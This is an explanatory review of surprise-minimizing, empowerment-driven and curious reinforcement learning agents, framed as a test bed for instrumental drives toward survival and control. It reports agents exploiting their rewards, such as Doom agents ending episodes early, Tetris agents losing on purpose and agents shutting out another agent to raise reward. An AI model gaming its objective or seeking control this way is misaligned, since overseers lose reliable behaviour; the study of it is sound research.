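# What surprise-minimizing, empowerment-driven and curious reinforcement learning agents show about emergent control of the environment

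## How can surprise, empowerment and curiosity train an agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. In most applications, a person decides what earns a high score, such as winning a game or walking without falling. In one line of research, there is no set task, and a formula computes the score from the agent's own experience.

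Three kinds of reward formula recur in this work. Surprise minimization rewards the agent for reaching situations similar to those it has already encountered. Empowerment rewards it for being in situations where its actions could make a large difference to what happens next. Curiosity is a family of formulas that reward novelty, failed predictions or learning. None of these formulas refers to control of the surroundings, but each gives an agent different reasons to change its surroundings or leave them alone. These agents are therefore a small test bed for a much larger claim in AI safety, that general agents with almost any goal would seek survival, resources and control because these serve so many different goals. Writers call such tendencies instrumental drives.

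### States, actions and rewards

At every time step the world is in some state s, and the agent picks an action a. The two together settle how probable each next state s′ is. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state, and the policy is the part that training changes. An episode is one run from a starting state to a stopping point, for example a single game of Tetris. After each step the agent gets a reward r, and training looks for the policy with the largest expected total. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on the field, writes the objective as

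J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]

E is an average over the runs that the policy could produce, and γ is a discount factor, at most 1, that can make later rewards count for less. Because the sum includes future rewards, a trained agent may pass through low-reward states to reach higher-reward ones.

Many agents see only part of the state, for instance through a camera. Researchers call this partial observability, and they call what the agent sees an observation.

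A task reward, or extrinsic reward, is the score that a designer attaches to a task. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) note that most successes of reinforcement learning relied on task rewards that arrive often and guide the agent well, like the running score of a video game, and that such rewards are hard to engineer for each new environment. An intrinsic reward avoids this problem because the agent generates it. Under Belikov's strict criterion, the computation may use only what the agent observes during its lifetime, and no hidden properties of the environment. Somebody still has to choose the formula, the model inside it and the variables it covers, and those choices matter a great deal.

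### Surprise, entropy and mutual information

All three rewards draw on information theory. The surprise of an observation x is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to it:

surprise(x) = −log₂ p(x)

Surprise is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. An event that is certain to happen has 0 bits of surprise, a fair coin landing heads has 1 bit, and an event with probability one eighth has 3 bits. Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *The free energy principle for action and perception*, warn that the term "surprise" has caused much confusion, because it refers to how atypical an event is, not to a feeling. "Curiosity" and "empowerment", as names of rewards, do not refer to feelings either.

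Entropy is the average surprise of a random quantity X:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Entropy is low when a few outcomes take nearly all the probability and high when the probability spreads out. Ten equally likely outcomes have an entropy of about 3.32 bits. In his information theory textbook, MacKay (2003) writes the entropy of a quantity with two outcomes as H₂(f), where f is the probability of one of them. It peaks at 1 bit when f is one half. State entropy measures how spread out an agent's visits are across states.

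The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average surprise that remains about Y for someone who already knows X. Subtracting it from the full entropy gives the mutual information, the amount that X reveals about Y:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

A toy example lets us compare the three rewards. A room has a lamp with a loose contact. At each time step the lamp is on or off with probability one half, regardless of its previous state, so its entropy is 1 bit. The agent can set a wall switch to one of three positions. Neutral leaves the lamp flickering, another position holds it on, and the third holds it off. The agent can also jam the switch permanently in its current position. The state includes only whether the lamp is on or off.

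### Minimizing surprise

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, the work behind much of the research on surprise-minimizing agents, set the reward at

r(s) = log p(s)

where p is a model that the agent keeps fitting to the states it has met so far in the episode. This is surprise with the sign reversed, so familiar states pay best. The link to state entropy is an inequality. Summed over an episode, the entropy of the states can never exceed the expected total surprise under the model, and the two are equal when the model is accurate. Pushing surprise down therefore lowers a ceiling on state entropy.

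Suppose the model in the lamp room is a running count of how often each state has occurred, with both counts starting at one. If the agent sets the switch to "on" at once and leaves it there, the model gives "on" a probability of 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second and 3/4 at the third, and the surprise at each step shrinks towards zero. Over 100 steps the total surprise is log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits. If the agent leaves the lamp flickering, the total is a little over 100 bits. Training will therefore favour policies that keep the lamp in one state. At the outset "on" and "off" are equally good, but once the lamp has been on for a while, keeping it on produces less surprise than switching it off.

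Some ways of stabilizing the environment increase surprise before they reduce it. Berseth and colleagues illustrate this with a cartoon robot outdoors in changeable weather. Building a shelter takes the robot through unfamiliar states, and the steady conditions indoors make up for them only later. If the episode is short or the agent discounts future rewards heavily, building the shelter could therefore not be worthwhile.

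The lamp also gives the agent something to do only because it flickers by itself. Had it been steady from the start, an agent that did nothing would have earned the maximum. Berseth and colleagues call an environment unstable when disruptive events keep raising state entropy unless the agent acts against them, and their method is meant for such environments. (An agent free to face a blank wall would have another way out; that is the dark room problem, the objection that minimizing surprise may only mean staying where nothing happens.)

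The idea of minimizing surprise comes from biology. Living bodies keep their temperature and chemistry within narrow bounds, which physiologists call homeostasis. The free energy principle, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, generalizes from this. As Buckley and colleagues summarize the argument, organisms resist a tendency to disorder, so they must avoid events that are atypical for their kind, as a fish must avoid being out of water. An organism cannot compute its surprise directly. According to the theory, it instead minimizes an upper bound on surprise, called free energy, partly by revising its model and partly by acting until its sensations match its expectations.

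In Buckley and colleagues' account, the expectations encode what the organism needs, such as a certain temperature, and perhaps come from evolution. The reinforcement learning agent of Berseth and colleagues instead learns what is normal from the current episode. It has no built-in preference for light over darkness, and its objective favors any conditions it can make regular.

### Seeking what the agent cannot yet predict

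Curiosity looks at first like the same reward with the opposite sign. In the oldest version, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, the agent carries a model that predicts the next state from the present state and action, and the reward is the size of the error:

r = ‖prediction(s, a) − s′‖

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) treats this as the ancestor of a large class of later methods. One of them, by Burda and colleagues, rewards the agent according to how surprising a compressed description of the next observation is, measured as −log p(next observation | present observation, action).

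Besides having opposite signs, the two rewards measure different things. Surprise minimization, as Berseth and colleagues define it, scores a state by how common it is, whereas prediction error measures how poorly the model predicted the state from the previous one. Suppose the lamp strictly alternated between on and off. Each state would still occur half the time, so a surprise minimizer with a simple frequency model would keep incurring 1 bit of surprise per step and would still have reason to hold the lamp in one state. A prediction-error agent would learn the pattern and then get no reward from it.

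The same agent receives a reward of 1 bit per step for as long as it watches the lamp that flickers at random. Fixing the lamp would cut that reward to zero, so the agent leaves it unfixed and keeps it in view. Other parts of the room give high rewards at first, but those rewards shrink as the model improves, while the lamp's reward stays the same. Researchers call this the noisy television problem, after the standard example of a screen full of static. Bhaskara and Wang describe such an agent as stuck, since no amount of training teaches a model to predict real randomness.

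Other members of the family define the reward differently, and the lamp separates them.

Novelty rewards are higher for states that the agent has seldom visited. A lamp with two states soon stops being novel, however it switches between them. A screen of random pixels stays novel because its picture practically never repeats. Belikov accordingly lists novelty, together with prediction error, among the rewards that can leave an agent watching noise.

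Learning progress rewards an agent for improving its model. Schmidhuber proposed this reward, also in 1991, and *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) identifies it as the first proposed solution to the noisy television problem. The reward is the prediction error before a training update minus the error after it. On the random lamp, that difference averages about zero. Bhaskara and Wang put both of Schmidhuber's rewards into one formula, the present error minus a baseline. A baseline of zero gives raw prediction error, and a baseline equal to the error just after the update gives learning progress. For the baseline in their own method, they train a second network to estimate the error that would remain however long the model trained. The best numerical guess for the lamp is one half, which is wrong by one half at every step. The baseline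 is also one half, so the reward is zero. In a small grid world that mixes learnable with purely random transitions, their agents learned faster and ended with more accurate models than agents rewarded for raw prediction error or for reaching rarely visited states.

Information gain is the expected reduction of uncertainty, so its effect depends on what the agent is uncertain about. If the agent does not know whether the lamp is random or follows a hidden pattern, watching it is rewarding only until the agent finds out. But information gain can also refer to uncertainty about the present state of the world. Belikov gives the example of a fair die, whose result is unknown before each throw and known afterwards, so every throw yields ln 6 nats, about 2.6 bits, however often it is thrown. By that measure each glance at the lamp yields 1 bit, so the agent is rewarded for watching it indefinitely,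 which is the noisy-television problem that information gain was meant to solve.

This family draws on the study of how children learn. Burda and colleagues cite developmental psychologists who think intrinsic motivation drives early development, when babies explore without a goal and learn skills that become useful later.

### Keeping options open

Empowerment is a way of measuring how prepared an agent is. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) gives the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle in sight and without working out how it might affect their lives. The paper attributes such choices to a general preference for being prepared. Empowerment came out of artificial life, the study of lifelike behaviour in simulated organisms. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) observes that a bacterium with more sugar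 around it, a chimpanzee with higher rank in its troop and a person with more money in the bank all have more options.

Formally, empowerment is the largest amount of information that the agent's behaviour can transmit to its future states or observations from where it stands:

E(s) = max I(behaviour; future state | s)

The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. Engineers call the same quantity channel capacity and use it to measure the most information that a telephone line or a disk can carry reliably. Here the channel runs from the agent's actions through the world and back to its senses. Salge and colleagues show that in a world without chance, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach.

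An agent beside a working switch can turn the lamp on or off, so it can reach two states and its empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If the switch jams, the agent can reach only one state and its empowerment over the lamp is zero, even if the lamp stays lit. Empowerment is also zero if the agent can work the switch but cannot see the lamp, because influence counts only if the agent can perceive it. A second lamp with its own switch, and time to set both, would raise empowerment to 2 bits. Rewarding empowerment therefore encourages the agent to go where there are working switches and keep them working. Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death, and derive a natural aversion to dying from this.

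Empowerment also depends on how many steps the agent has to act. An agent three paces from the switch cannot affect the lamp in the next step, but over four steps it has the full bit of influence. Klyubin and colleagues therefore define empowerment for sequences of n actions, where n is the number of steps the agent can plan ahead.

Empowerment in this sense measures what the agent could do, so an agent standing by the switch earns the reward even if it never touches it. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this potential empowerment and distinguishes it from effective empowerment, the information that a given set of behaviours actually transmits. The paper rewards its agents for potential empowerment and treats behaviour as a choice among whole policies that can react to events along the way. An agent rewarded for effective empowerment would have to keep setting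 the lamp's switch to on or off with equal probability. The lamp would look just as disorderly as before, with an entropy of 1 bit, but the agent would now be causing the disorder. Belikov warns of this failure, in which an agent becomes absorbed in flipping a switch with many settings because the feedback is immediate and predictable.

Noise lowers empowerment. Suppose the lamp fails to follow the switch 10% of the time. Each action then leaves H₂(0.1) = 0.469 bits of uncertainty about its result, and empowerment falls to 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. MacKay gives the same figure, rounded to 0.53, for the capacity of a disk drive that flips one bit in ten. If the lamp failed to follow the switch half the time, empowerment would be zero. With the 10% fault, an empowerment-driven agent therefore gains up to 0.469 bits per step by repairing the wiring. Like the surprise minimizer, it has a reason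 to remove disorder, but only disorder that comes between its actions and their results, and it has no reason to remove its own options.

The table gives the long-run reward per step, in bits, after the models have learned all they can. Empowerment here means potential empowerment over the lamp when the agent is within reach of the switch.

| Situation | Surprise minimization | Prediction-error curiosity | Empowerment |
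|---|---|---|---|
| Switch works, in neutral; lamp flickers | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Switch works and holds the lamp on | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Switch jammed at "on" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch jammed in neutral; lamp flickers | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Switch at "on", but the lamp fails to follow 10% of the time | −0.469 | 0.469 | 0.531 |

Fixing the lamp makes no difference in the last column, and jamming the switch makes none in the first two. These numbers depend on counting only the lamp as part of the state. If the state also included the agent's position, its empowerment would rise wherever it had room to move. Ji and colleagues restrict the variables in their experiments because an agent could otherwise score well by disturbing things that it controls but that don't matter.

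### Three meanings of control

Saying that an agent "controls its environment" can mean three things. The agent may stabilize the environment by reducing disorder, which state entropy measures. It may preserve its capacity to act, meaning what it could still bring about, which empowerment measures. Or it may constrain other objects or agents, for example by walling them in, blocking a path or locking a door. The surprise, empowerment and curiosity rewards have no term for constraining, so where it appears, it is a means to something else.

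The lamp room already shows how surprise minimization and empowerment differ. A switch jammed at "on" gives perfect stability and no capacity, while an agent that flicks a working switch at random has full capacity in a disorderly room. The example also covers constraining another agent if the 10% failure comes from a cat batting the switch the wrong way, rather than from faulty wiring. The figures stay the same because the formulas don't depend on the source of the noise. Belikov notes more generally that other agents add variability to the results of one's actions. Shutting the cat out now raises the reward of both the surprise minimizer and the empowerment-driven agent by 0.469 bits per step. The prediction-error agent, if it had set the switch to "on" at all, would lose 0.469 bits by doing so.

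An observer who saw only the closed door could not tell which of the first two rewards had led the agent to close it. Jamming the switch at "on" would distinguish them. It stops the cat just as effectively as the closed door, so the surprise minimizer again gains 0.469 bits per step, but the empowerment-driven agent loses the 0.531 bits it had.

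## Do surprise-minimizing agents learn to stabilize their environment?

The lamp room has one source of disorder and a switch that stops it. In a video game or a simulated body, an agent has to find a course of action that keeps things regular and stick to it as its surroundings change. Berseth and colleagues wrote an algorithm for such settings called SMiRL (surprise minimizing reinforcement learning). Most of the evidence on how surprise minimizers behave comes from their experiments and from later work with the same formula. Their agents learned to play Tetris, dodge fireballs and keep their balance without a task reward. It is less clear how much of this was due to the reward formula alone, because the team chose tasks that suit it and changed what happened when an agent died.

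### How SMiRL works

Each episode begins with a record that holds only the first state. At every step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and the algorithm scores that state by its log-probability under a density model, a simple statistical summary of the record. The algorithm adds the new state to the record and refits the model only after this scoring, so the state cannot raise its own score. At the end of the episode the algorithm wipes the record but keeps the policy, which continues to improve over many episodes.

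The agent scores states against a changing record, so the same Tetris board can be familiar in one episode and strange in another, and the board alone does not determine the reward. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that a problem is Markovian, meaning that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. Berseth and colleagues restore this property by giving the policy two extra inputs, the density model's current parameters and the number of steps so far. Together with the board, these determine the score of any next state and how the model will change after it.

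The extra inputs also let the policy account for future changes in the model. Berseth (2020), in *Emergent behavior by minimizing chaos*, a plain-language account of the work, says the agent can earn more reward either by going to states that are already familiar or by going to states that will change the model so that later states become familiar. Berseth attributes the complex behaviour to the second strategy. An agent limited to the first would have little reason to leave the conditions it started in.

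### One cell of a Tetris board

For Tetris, the density model treats each cell of the board as a separate coin with its own probability of being filled. The log-probability of a board is a sum over cells:

log p(board) = Σ [ sᵢ log θᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) log(1 − θᵢ) ]

Here sᵢ is 1 if cell i is filled and 0 if it is empty, and θᵢ is the model's estimate of how often that cell is filled, based on the episode so far.

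Suppose both counts for one cell high on the board start at one, as with the lamp. With a raw fraction, a cell that had always been empty would be infinitely surprising the first time a piece filled it. The cell stays empty for three steps, with surprises of 1, 0.58 and 0.42 bits, a total of 2 bits. At the fourth step, a badly placed piece may fill it. The table shows three possible continuations up to step 7.

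| What happens from step 4 | Surprise at steps 4 to 7 (bits) | Total for all 7 steps | 7 × entropy of the cell's frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cell stays empty | 0.32, 0.26, 0.22, 0.19 | 3.00 | 0 |
| A piece fills it; the agent clears it at step 5 | 2.32, 0.58, 0.49, 0.42 | 5.81 | 4.14 |
| A piece fills it and it stays filled | 2.32, 1.58, 1.22, 1.00 | 8.13 | 6.90 |

Keeping the cell empty produces the least surprise, and clearing it promptly produces less than leaving it filled. But the surprise in the bottom row is also falling. After a few hundred steps, the model would assign a high probability to a filled cell, and the surprise per step would be close to zero. A board that stays full would therefore eventually produce almost no surprise under the formula, which matters for how the experiments handle a lost game.

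The last two columns show the bound on state entropy at work: the total surprise is never below the entropy. To see why, suppose the next state follows a distribution d, and the model has settled on a distribution p before the state arrives. The expected surprise then splits into two parts:

E[−log p(s)] = H(d) + KL(d‖p)

The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model is from the true distribution, and it is never negative. If a cell is filled a quarter of the time, its entropy is 0.81 bits. A model that puts the chance at one half averages 1 bit of surprise, and the extra 0.19 bits come from the model's error. Average surprise, summed over the steps of an episode, is therefore an upper bound on state entropy.

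The bound applies to disorder within a single episode. An agent could keep the board in one arrangement in half its episodes and in the mirror image in the other half. Surprise would be low in every episode, because the model starts afresh each time, even though the states pooled over all episodes would be quite spread out.

### Tetris and Doom

The Tetris experiment used a small board of four by ten squares and pieces of three squares instead of the standard four. Pieces keep arriving whatever the agent does, so the board fills up unless the agent completes rows, which then vanish. Berseth and colleagues trained agents in six runs, each with a different random seed. Berseth reports that after 2,000 epochs of training, the agents played almost perfectly and no longer died, meaning that the stack no longer reached the top.

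Not every intrinsic reward produces this behavior. The team ran two curiosity methods on the same game: the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM), which rewards prediction error, and random network distillation (RND), which rewards observations unlike those the agent has trained on. Berseth says the ICM agent made more and more distinct patterns of blocks instead of clearing them, and its game scores got worse over time. SMiRL did about as well as an agent trained directly on the task reward. Berseth also shows the density model during a game. Over the episode, the model increasingly predicts blocks only in the bottom row, and the agent has to keep completing rows to match that prediction.

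Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) later ran the same Tetris code with five seeds in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* and again found that surprise-minimizing agents consistently survived to the 200-step limit. Berseth is a co-author, so this is not an outside replication. The paper also reports that surprise minimization was a better learning signal than the game's own reward for clearing rows. However, its appendix lists the task reward as −100 for a losing move and zero for everything else. Agents learn slowly from such a sparse signal, so beating it is a modest achievement.

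The other games come from VizDoom, a research version of the shooter Doom. In two scenarios, TakeCover and DefendTheLine, enemies throw fireballs at the agent. The agents learned to dodge them, again over six seeds. According to Berseth, fireball explosions look unusual, so an agent that avoids unusual states has to avoid being hit.

The Tetris agent reduces disorder on the board by completing rows, which then disappear. An agent that dodges fireballs doesn't stop them and only keeps its own experience regular. Both count equally as success under the surprise-minimizing objective, but only the Tetris agent stabilizes its environment in the ordinary sense.

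### Accepting surprise now for calm later

A third game, Haunted House, tests whether an agent will go through unfamiliar states to reach lasting calm, like the cartoon robot that builds a shelter. Enemies chase the agent through a building. There is a safe room that they cannot enter, but the way to it leads through doors whose positions change from episode to episode. The trip is therefore surprising, and the quiet afterwards has to make up for it. (The agent sees only part of the building, which brings in complications of its own.)

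SMiRL agents reached the safe room only after the team added a count-based exploration bonus, an extra reward for states the agent had seldom visited. The abstract of the published paper, which Berseth and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2021, lists escaping enemies in a maze among the things the agents did without task-specific reward. That is literally true, because an exploration bonus is not a task reward. But the experiment only partly supports the idea that minimizing surprise leads agents to seek shelter. The surprise reward can make a calm refuge worth staying in once the agent has found it, but it gave too little help with finding it. An agent that has never experienced the calm has no data from which to learn that going there brings more reward.

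### Keeping a body upright

The remaining experiments use a simulated humanoid, with 12 seeds per task. In Cliff, it starts out sliding towards an edge. In Treadmill, it stands on a small platform that moves backwards, and in Pedestal it faces random pushes and thrown objects. The measure of success is how often the humanoid avoids falling.

On the cliff, the surprise-minimizing agent learned to brace against the ground and steady itself at the edge, which greatly reduced its falls. On the treadmill, it learned to jump forward, which kept it on for longer. Berseth reports that the ICM agent instead jumped off the cliff and rolled around on the treadmill, producing as many and as varied falls as it could. Falling puts a body in positions it rarely occupies otherwise, which ICM rewards and surprise minimization discourages.

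These are good examples of an agent controlling its own body, but the treadmill keeps running and the objects keep flying at the pedestal. An engineer might call the result learned balance, and a physiologist might compare it with homeostasis, the analogy Berseth and colleagues started from.

### When is an environment unstable?

Berseth and colleagues intend SMiRL for unstable environments, which they propose to identify with a measurement called the relative entropy gap. It compares the state entropy of three policies: one trained with SMiRL, one trained with the novelty-seeking RND, and an untrained one that acts at random. The gap is positive in a stable environment, where the random policy should have nearly as little entropy as SMiRL and RND should have much more. It is negative in an unstable environment, where the random policy should have about as much entropy as RND, and SMiRL far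 less than either.

The gap is −43.4 in DefendTheLine and −10.4 in Tetris. In the Atari game Berzerk it is +14.3, which puts Berzerk among the stable environments. The signs are easier to interpret than the sizes, because entropy is summed over all the variables in a state, and a game screen has many more variables than a small Tetris board.

The gap depends partly on SMiRL's own performance. If order were possible in a chaotic game but SMiRL failed to learn how to create it, the SMiRL policy would end up close to the random one, and the game would not be classed as unstable. A negative gap therefore partly reflects SMiRL's success. It fairly describes where the method had instability to reduce, but it can't independently predict where the method will work, because measuring the gap requires training the agent first.

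A designer could instead run the environment under a random or passive policy and check whether its entropy rises. This would detect disorder without SMiRL, but it would not show whether any agent could reduce that disorder. For example, rain on a window is as unpredictable as a Tetris game, but no policy can stop the rain.

### Death as a way out

In their appendix, Berseth and colleagues describe two changes to the games that affect whether these agents learn to survive. In the Doom tasks, the agent at first learned to end its episodes early, so they turned on god mode, a cheat setting that makes the player invulnerable. In Tetris, an agent could keep surprise low by quickly piling its pieces into a single tower and losing. They therefore added soft resets, which clear the board when the stack reaches the top but let the episode continue, so the agent can't escape the incoming pieces by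 losing.

Such measures are necessary because the reward, as in the Tetris cell example, is the logarithm of a probability and so is never above zero. Every further step slightly lowers the agent's total reward or at best leaves it unchanged, so an agent that can end the episode can avoid further losses by doing so. Leaving a full board on the screen for the rest of the episode after a lost game would not help, because a frozen board soon becomes perfectly familiar and therefore unsurprising.

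Other density models can instead give the agent an incentive to prolong the episode. Continuous quantities such as joint angles are often modeled with a Gaussian, or bell curve, for each variable. The height of a narrow bell curve can exceed 1, and its logarithm is then positive, so the agent gains reward from each further step. The units also matter, because recording the angles in degrees instead of radians lowers every reward by the same constant. This does not affect which policy is best when episodes have a fixed length, but when the agent can end an episode early, it can make stopping better than continuing.

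The humanoid results also depend on how episodes end. When the team stopped cutting episodes short, the treadmill task became hard to optimize.

So the agents' survival depends on both the reward and the rules about death. Minimizing surprise makes an agent avoid dying if death is disruptive and the agent has to experience the disruption. The experiments are designed to meet both conditions. This design is defensible, because fixed-length episodes are common in reinforcement learning and letting an agent leave the simulation by dying is itself artificial. Still, minimizing surprise did not lead the Doom agents to preserve themselves until the rules were changed so that death no longer ended the episode.

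### Tasks that nobody chose for the purpose

Berseth and colleagues call the behaviour emergent. In one sense this is right, since the formula does not mention rows, fireballs or falling. But each task is also scored on something that happens to improve when things stay regular: survival in Tetris, avoiding damage in Doom, and staying upright for the humanoid. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), who were not part of the original team, make this objection in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*. In their view, SMiRL avoids collapsing into inactivity by relying on environments that change by themselves, and by limiting its use to settings labelled unstable.

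Hugessen and colleagues provide the best test of the objection. They built two simple worlds that encourage opposite behaviors in a surprise-minimizing agent. In Butterflies, insects flutter at random around a grid, and the task score counts how many the agent catches. Each catch leaves one fewer moving thing, and surprise-minimizing agents learned to catch them. This proves little on a 10-by-10 grid, where even a random agent catches most of the butterflies. But on a 32-by-32 grid, where a random agent catches few, the surprise minimizer still learned to catch them. In the second world, a maze where only the agent moves, the surprise minimizer learned to stand still.

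They then tested agents on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games not chosen for being orderly or disorderly. In Seaquest, Space Invaders and Asterix, an agent trained on the game score had about the same state entropy as a random agent. Playing these games well doesn't make the screen more or less regular, so a reward for regularity is unrelated to the score. In the full Atari version of Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across busy lanes, the surprise minimizer scored zero.

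In all of these environments, though, including the maze, the surprise minimizer did what it was rewarded for and reached the lowest or nearly the lowest entropy of the agents compared. In only some environments did low entropy coincide with anything a person would recognize as skill. The stabilizing tendency is thus fairly robust in these tests, but the impressive behaviour depends on whether that tendency suits the task.

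Berseth argues that simulated worlds are unusual. In the real world, natural forces and other agents create plenty of novelty without anyone looking for it, and the hard part is maintaining an equilibrium. People build cities with water, food and power for this reason. This seems a reasonable description of a living body, which will starve if it stands still, but it applies less obviously to a program with no metabolism. Such an agent may have a quiet corner available, and whether it stabilizes its surroundings or retreats to the corner will depend on which is easier.

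### Adding a task reward or a target

In practice, a designer can combine surprise minimization with a task reward:

r = r_task + α · r_SMiRL

The weight α sets how much regularity counts. Berseth and colleagues found that the addition sped up learning, and two other groups have studied how much the effect depends on α.

Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*, trained a program to set hourly electricity prices for simulated office workers, who shift their consumption to save money. Each step is one day, and the task reward depends on what the building pays for energy. The program also received a bonus for reaching unsurprising states, weighted by α. With α at 0.12, the best value they found, the program converged after about 50,000 steps, compared with about 110,000 without the bonus, and reached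 the same final reward. Consumption was also more regular from day to day. At 0.01 the bonus had no noticeable effect. At 0.25 and above, the program settled on a worse pricing policy than it did without the bonus, perhaps because it explored too little.

This program stabilized other people's behaviour, or at least a simulation of it, by shifting consumption into the hours just before the expensive period every day. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting peaks would be bad for the grid on a large scale, and they attribute the problem to a cost that the task reward left out. The surprise term could not have made up for the omission, because a harmful peak at the same hour every day is predictable.

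A designer can also influence which kind of order the agent prefers. In their imitation experiments, Berseth and colleagues put chosen example states into the record before the episode began. This made similar states familiar from the first step, and the agents learned to steer towards them. It also brings SMiRL closer to the biological theory Buckley and colleagues describe, in which an organism has built-in expectations about the conditions it needs. Furutanpey and Dustdar point out that Friston and colleagues rely on such expectations to answer the dark room problem, and that a reward without preferences lacks them. In the imitation experiments, the designer supplies the preference through the examples.

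### What the density model takes for order

Berseth and colleagues found that an agent's behavior depends strongly on how it represents states. For example, the Tetris model does not capture relations between cells or the order of events, so a board that switched between two fixed patterns at every step would count as highly disordered, like the alternating lamp. An agent whose model captured the alternation would have no reason to interfere.

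Chen (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Generalization with Surprise Minimization*, added a surprise-minimizing bonus to the game score and compared two density models on games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically to test whether agents can handle levels they have not trained on. The record in this experiment covered recent training data from many episodes, so "familiar" meant typical of the agent's recent experience across those episodes.

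The simpler model fitted a separate Gaussian to the brightness of each pixel. In BossFight, where the player dodges lasers and tries to destroy a starship, the bonus improved scores on new levels throughout testing. In CoinRun, where the player runs and jumps past monsters to reach a coin, it lowered training scores and left test scores about the same. Agents performed poorly whenever the bonus dominated the game score.

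The second model was a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress images. It compressed each image into 100 numbers, and Chen measured surprise on those numbers. In CoinRun, this agent learned the training levels much faster than the others but did no better on new ones. Chen suspects the autoencoder had adapted too closely to the training levels. These runs also stopped at 9.3 million steps because of limited computing power, compared with 25 million for the simpler model, so the comparison is rough.

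Chen suggests that the bonus suits BossFight because surviving is part of the task, whereas CoinRun requires the player to search for something. The camera may also matter. In BossFight the background is static, and only the ships and their lasers move. In CoinRun the camera follows the player, so running towards the coin shifts the whole picture. That shift counts as disorder under a model of pixel brightness, even if only the player has moved within the level.

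## Does a surprise-minimizing agent control the world or avoid looking at it?

A camera that follows the player can make an orderly level look disorderly. An agent can also keep its view constant while the world around it changes, for instance by facing a wall. If the reward depends only on what the agent observes, facing the wall earns as much reward as bringing order to the world, and is usually easier. Neuroscientists and philosophers were arguing about this problem years before SMiRL existed. Their best-known answer suits animals, which inherit needs, better than an agent that starts every episode without any.

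### The dark room problem

An animal that only minimized surprise could apparently settle in a dark, silent room and never leave, but real animals play and explore. Critics raised this puzzle, called the dark room problem, against the free energy principle. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses it as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark).

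Friston replies that a dark room is unsurprising only to an organism that expects darkness. The room lowers H(s), the entropy of the sensations taken alone, but the organism minimizes H(s|m), their average surprise under a model m. The model includes everything that shapes the organism's expectations, such as its body and the traits it inherited through evolution.

Suppose an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 1% at any waking moment. Constant darkness has zero entropy, but every step of it carries −log₂ 0.01 = 6.64 bits of surprise, so the animal should leave. A cave dweller whose model gives darkness 99% gets only about 0.01 bits of surprise per step, so it should stay. Friston accepts this and points out that animals adapted to caves exist.

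In active inference, the theory of action that grew out of the free energy principle, the model gives preferred sensations a high probability from the start, so its expectations act something like goals. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues call this an optimism bias in *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (2020). For example, an agent that expects a comfortable temperature considers plans that lead to one more plausible than plans that lead to freezing, and it acts on the more plausible plans.

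### What the reply costs

Thornton objects in the dialogue that surprise can explain behaviour only once somebody has specified the model. He imagines four camera robots at a football ground, each minimizing surprise under a different way of assigning probabilities. When a pink blob appears in the picture, one robot crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's outline. Another assigns blobs the highest probability, so it does nothing. A third, which assigns high probability to texture, wanders off and finds a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth recognizes a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

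Clark answers that selection would eliminate robots with unsuitable models. Friston agrees, and sees that selection as free energy minimization on a slower time scale. In both views, much of the explanation now depends on how the model arose.

Sun and Firestone argue in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020) that hunger does not explain why a surprise-minimizing agent would leave a dark room, because a person lying in the dark can predict growing hunger. A built-in prediction such as "I don't linger in dark rooms" would explain it, but predictions of this kind can be made to fit any behavior. One could say, for example, that people dance because they predict that they will not stay still. Sun and Firestone compare this with the psychologist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky objected that such claims are either false or so flexible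 that they explain nothing.

Two groups replied. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, defend the optimistic predictions. Some are innate and held with great confidence, such as the expectation of adequate blood sugar. Others come from habit or from parents and peers. When a confident prediction fails, the organism acts to make it true instead of revising it. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, put more emphasis on future errors. An agent that minimizes expected free energy over a long horizon has a reason to gather information now, because knowing more will reduce its errors later. Leaving the room therefore lowers surprise in the long run, even though it raises it at first.

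In a second letter, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), Sun and Firestone add an intravenous drip and a thermostat to the room. This "Homeostatic Room" satisfies every bodily expectation, and people would still leave it. They also argue that a prediction counts as optimistic only relative to what someone wants, which brings back the desires the theory was supposed to replace. They ask whether the long run means a day, a lifetime or the history of the species. Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, attributes the problem to the theory's lack of desires, drives and reward signals.

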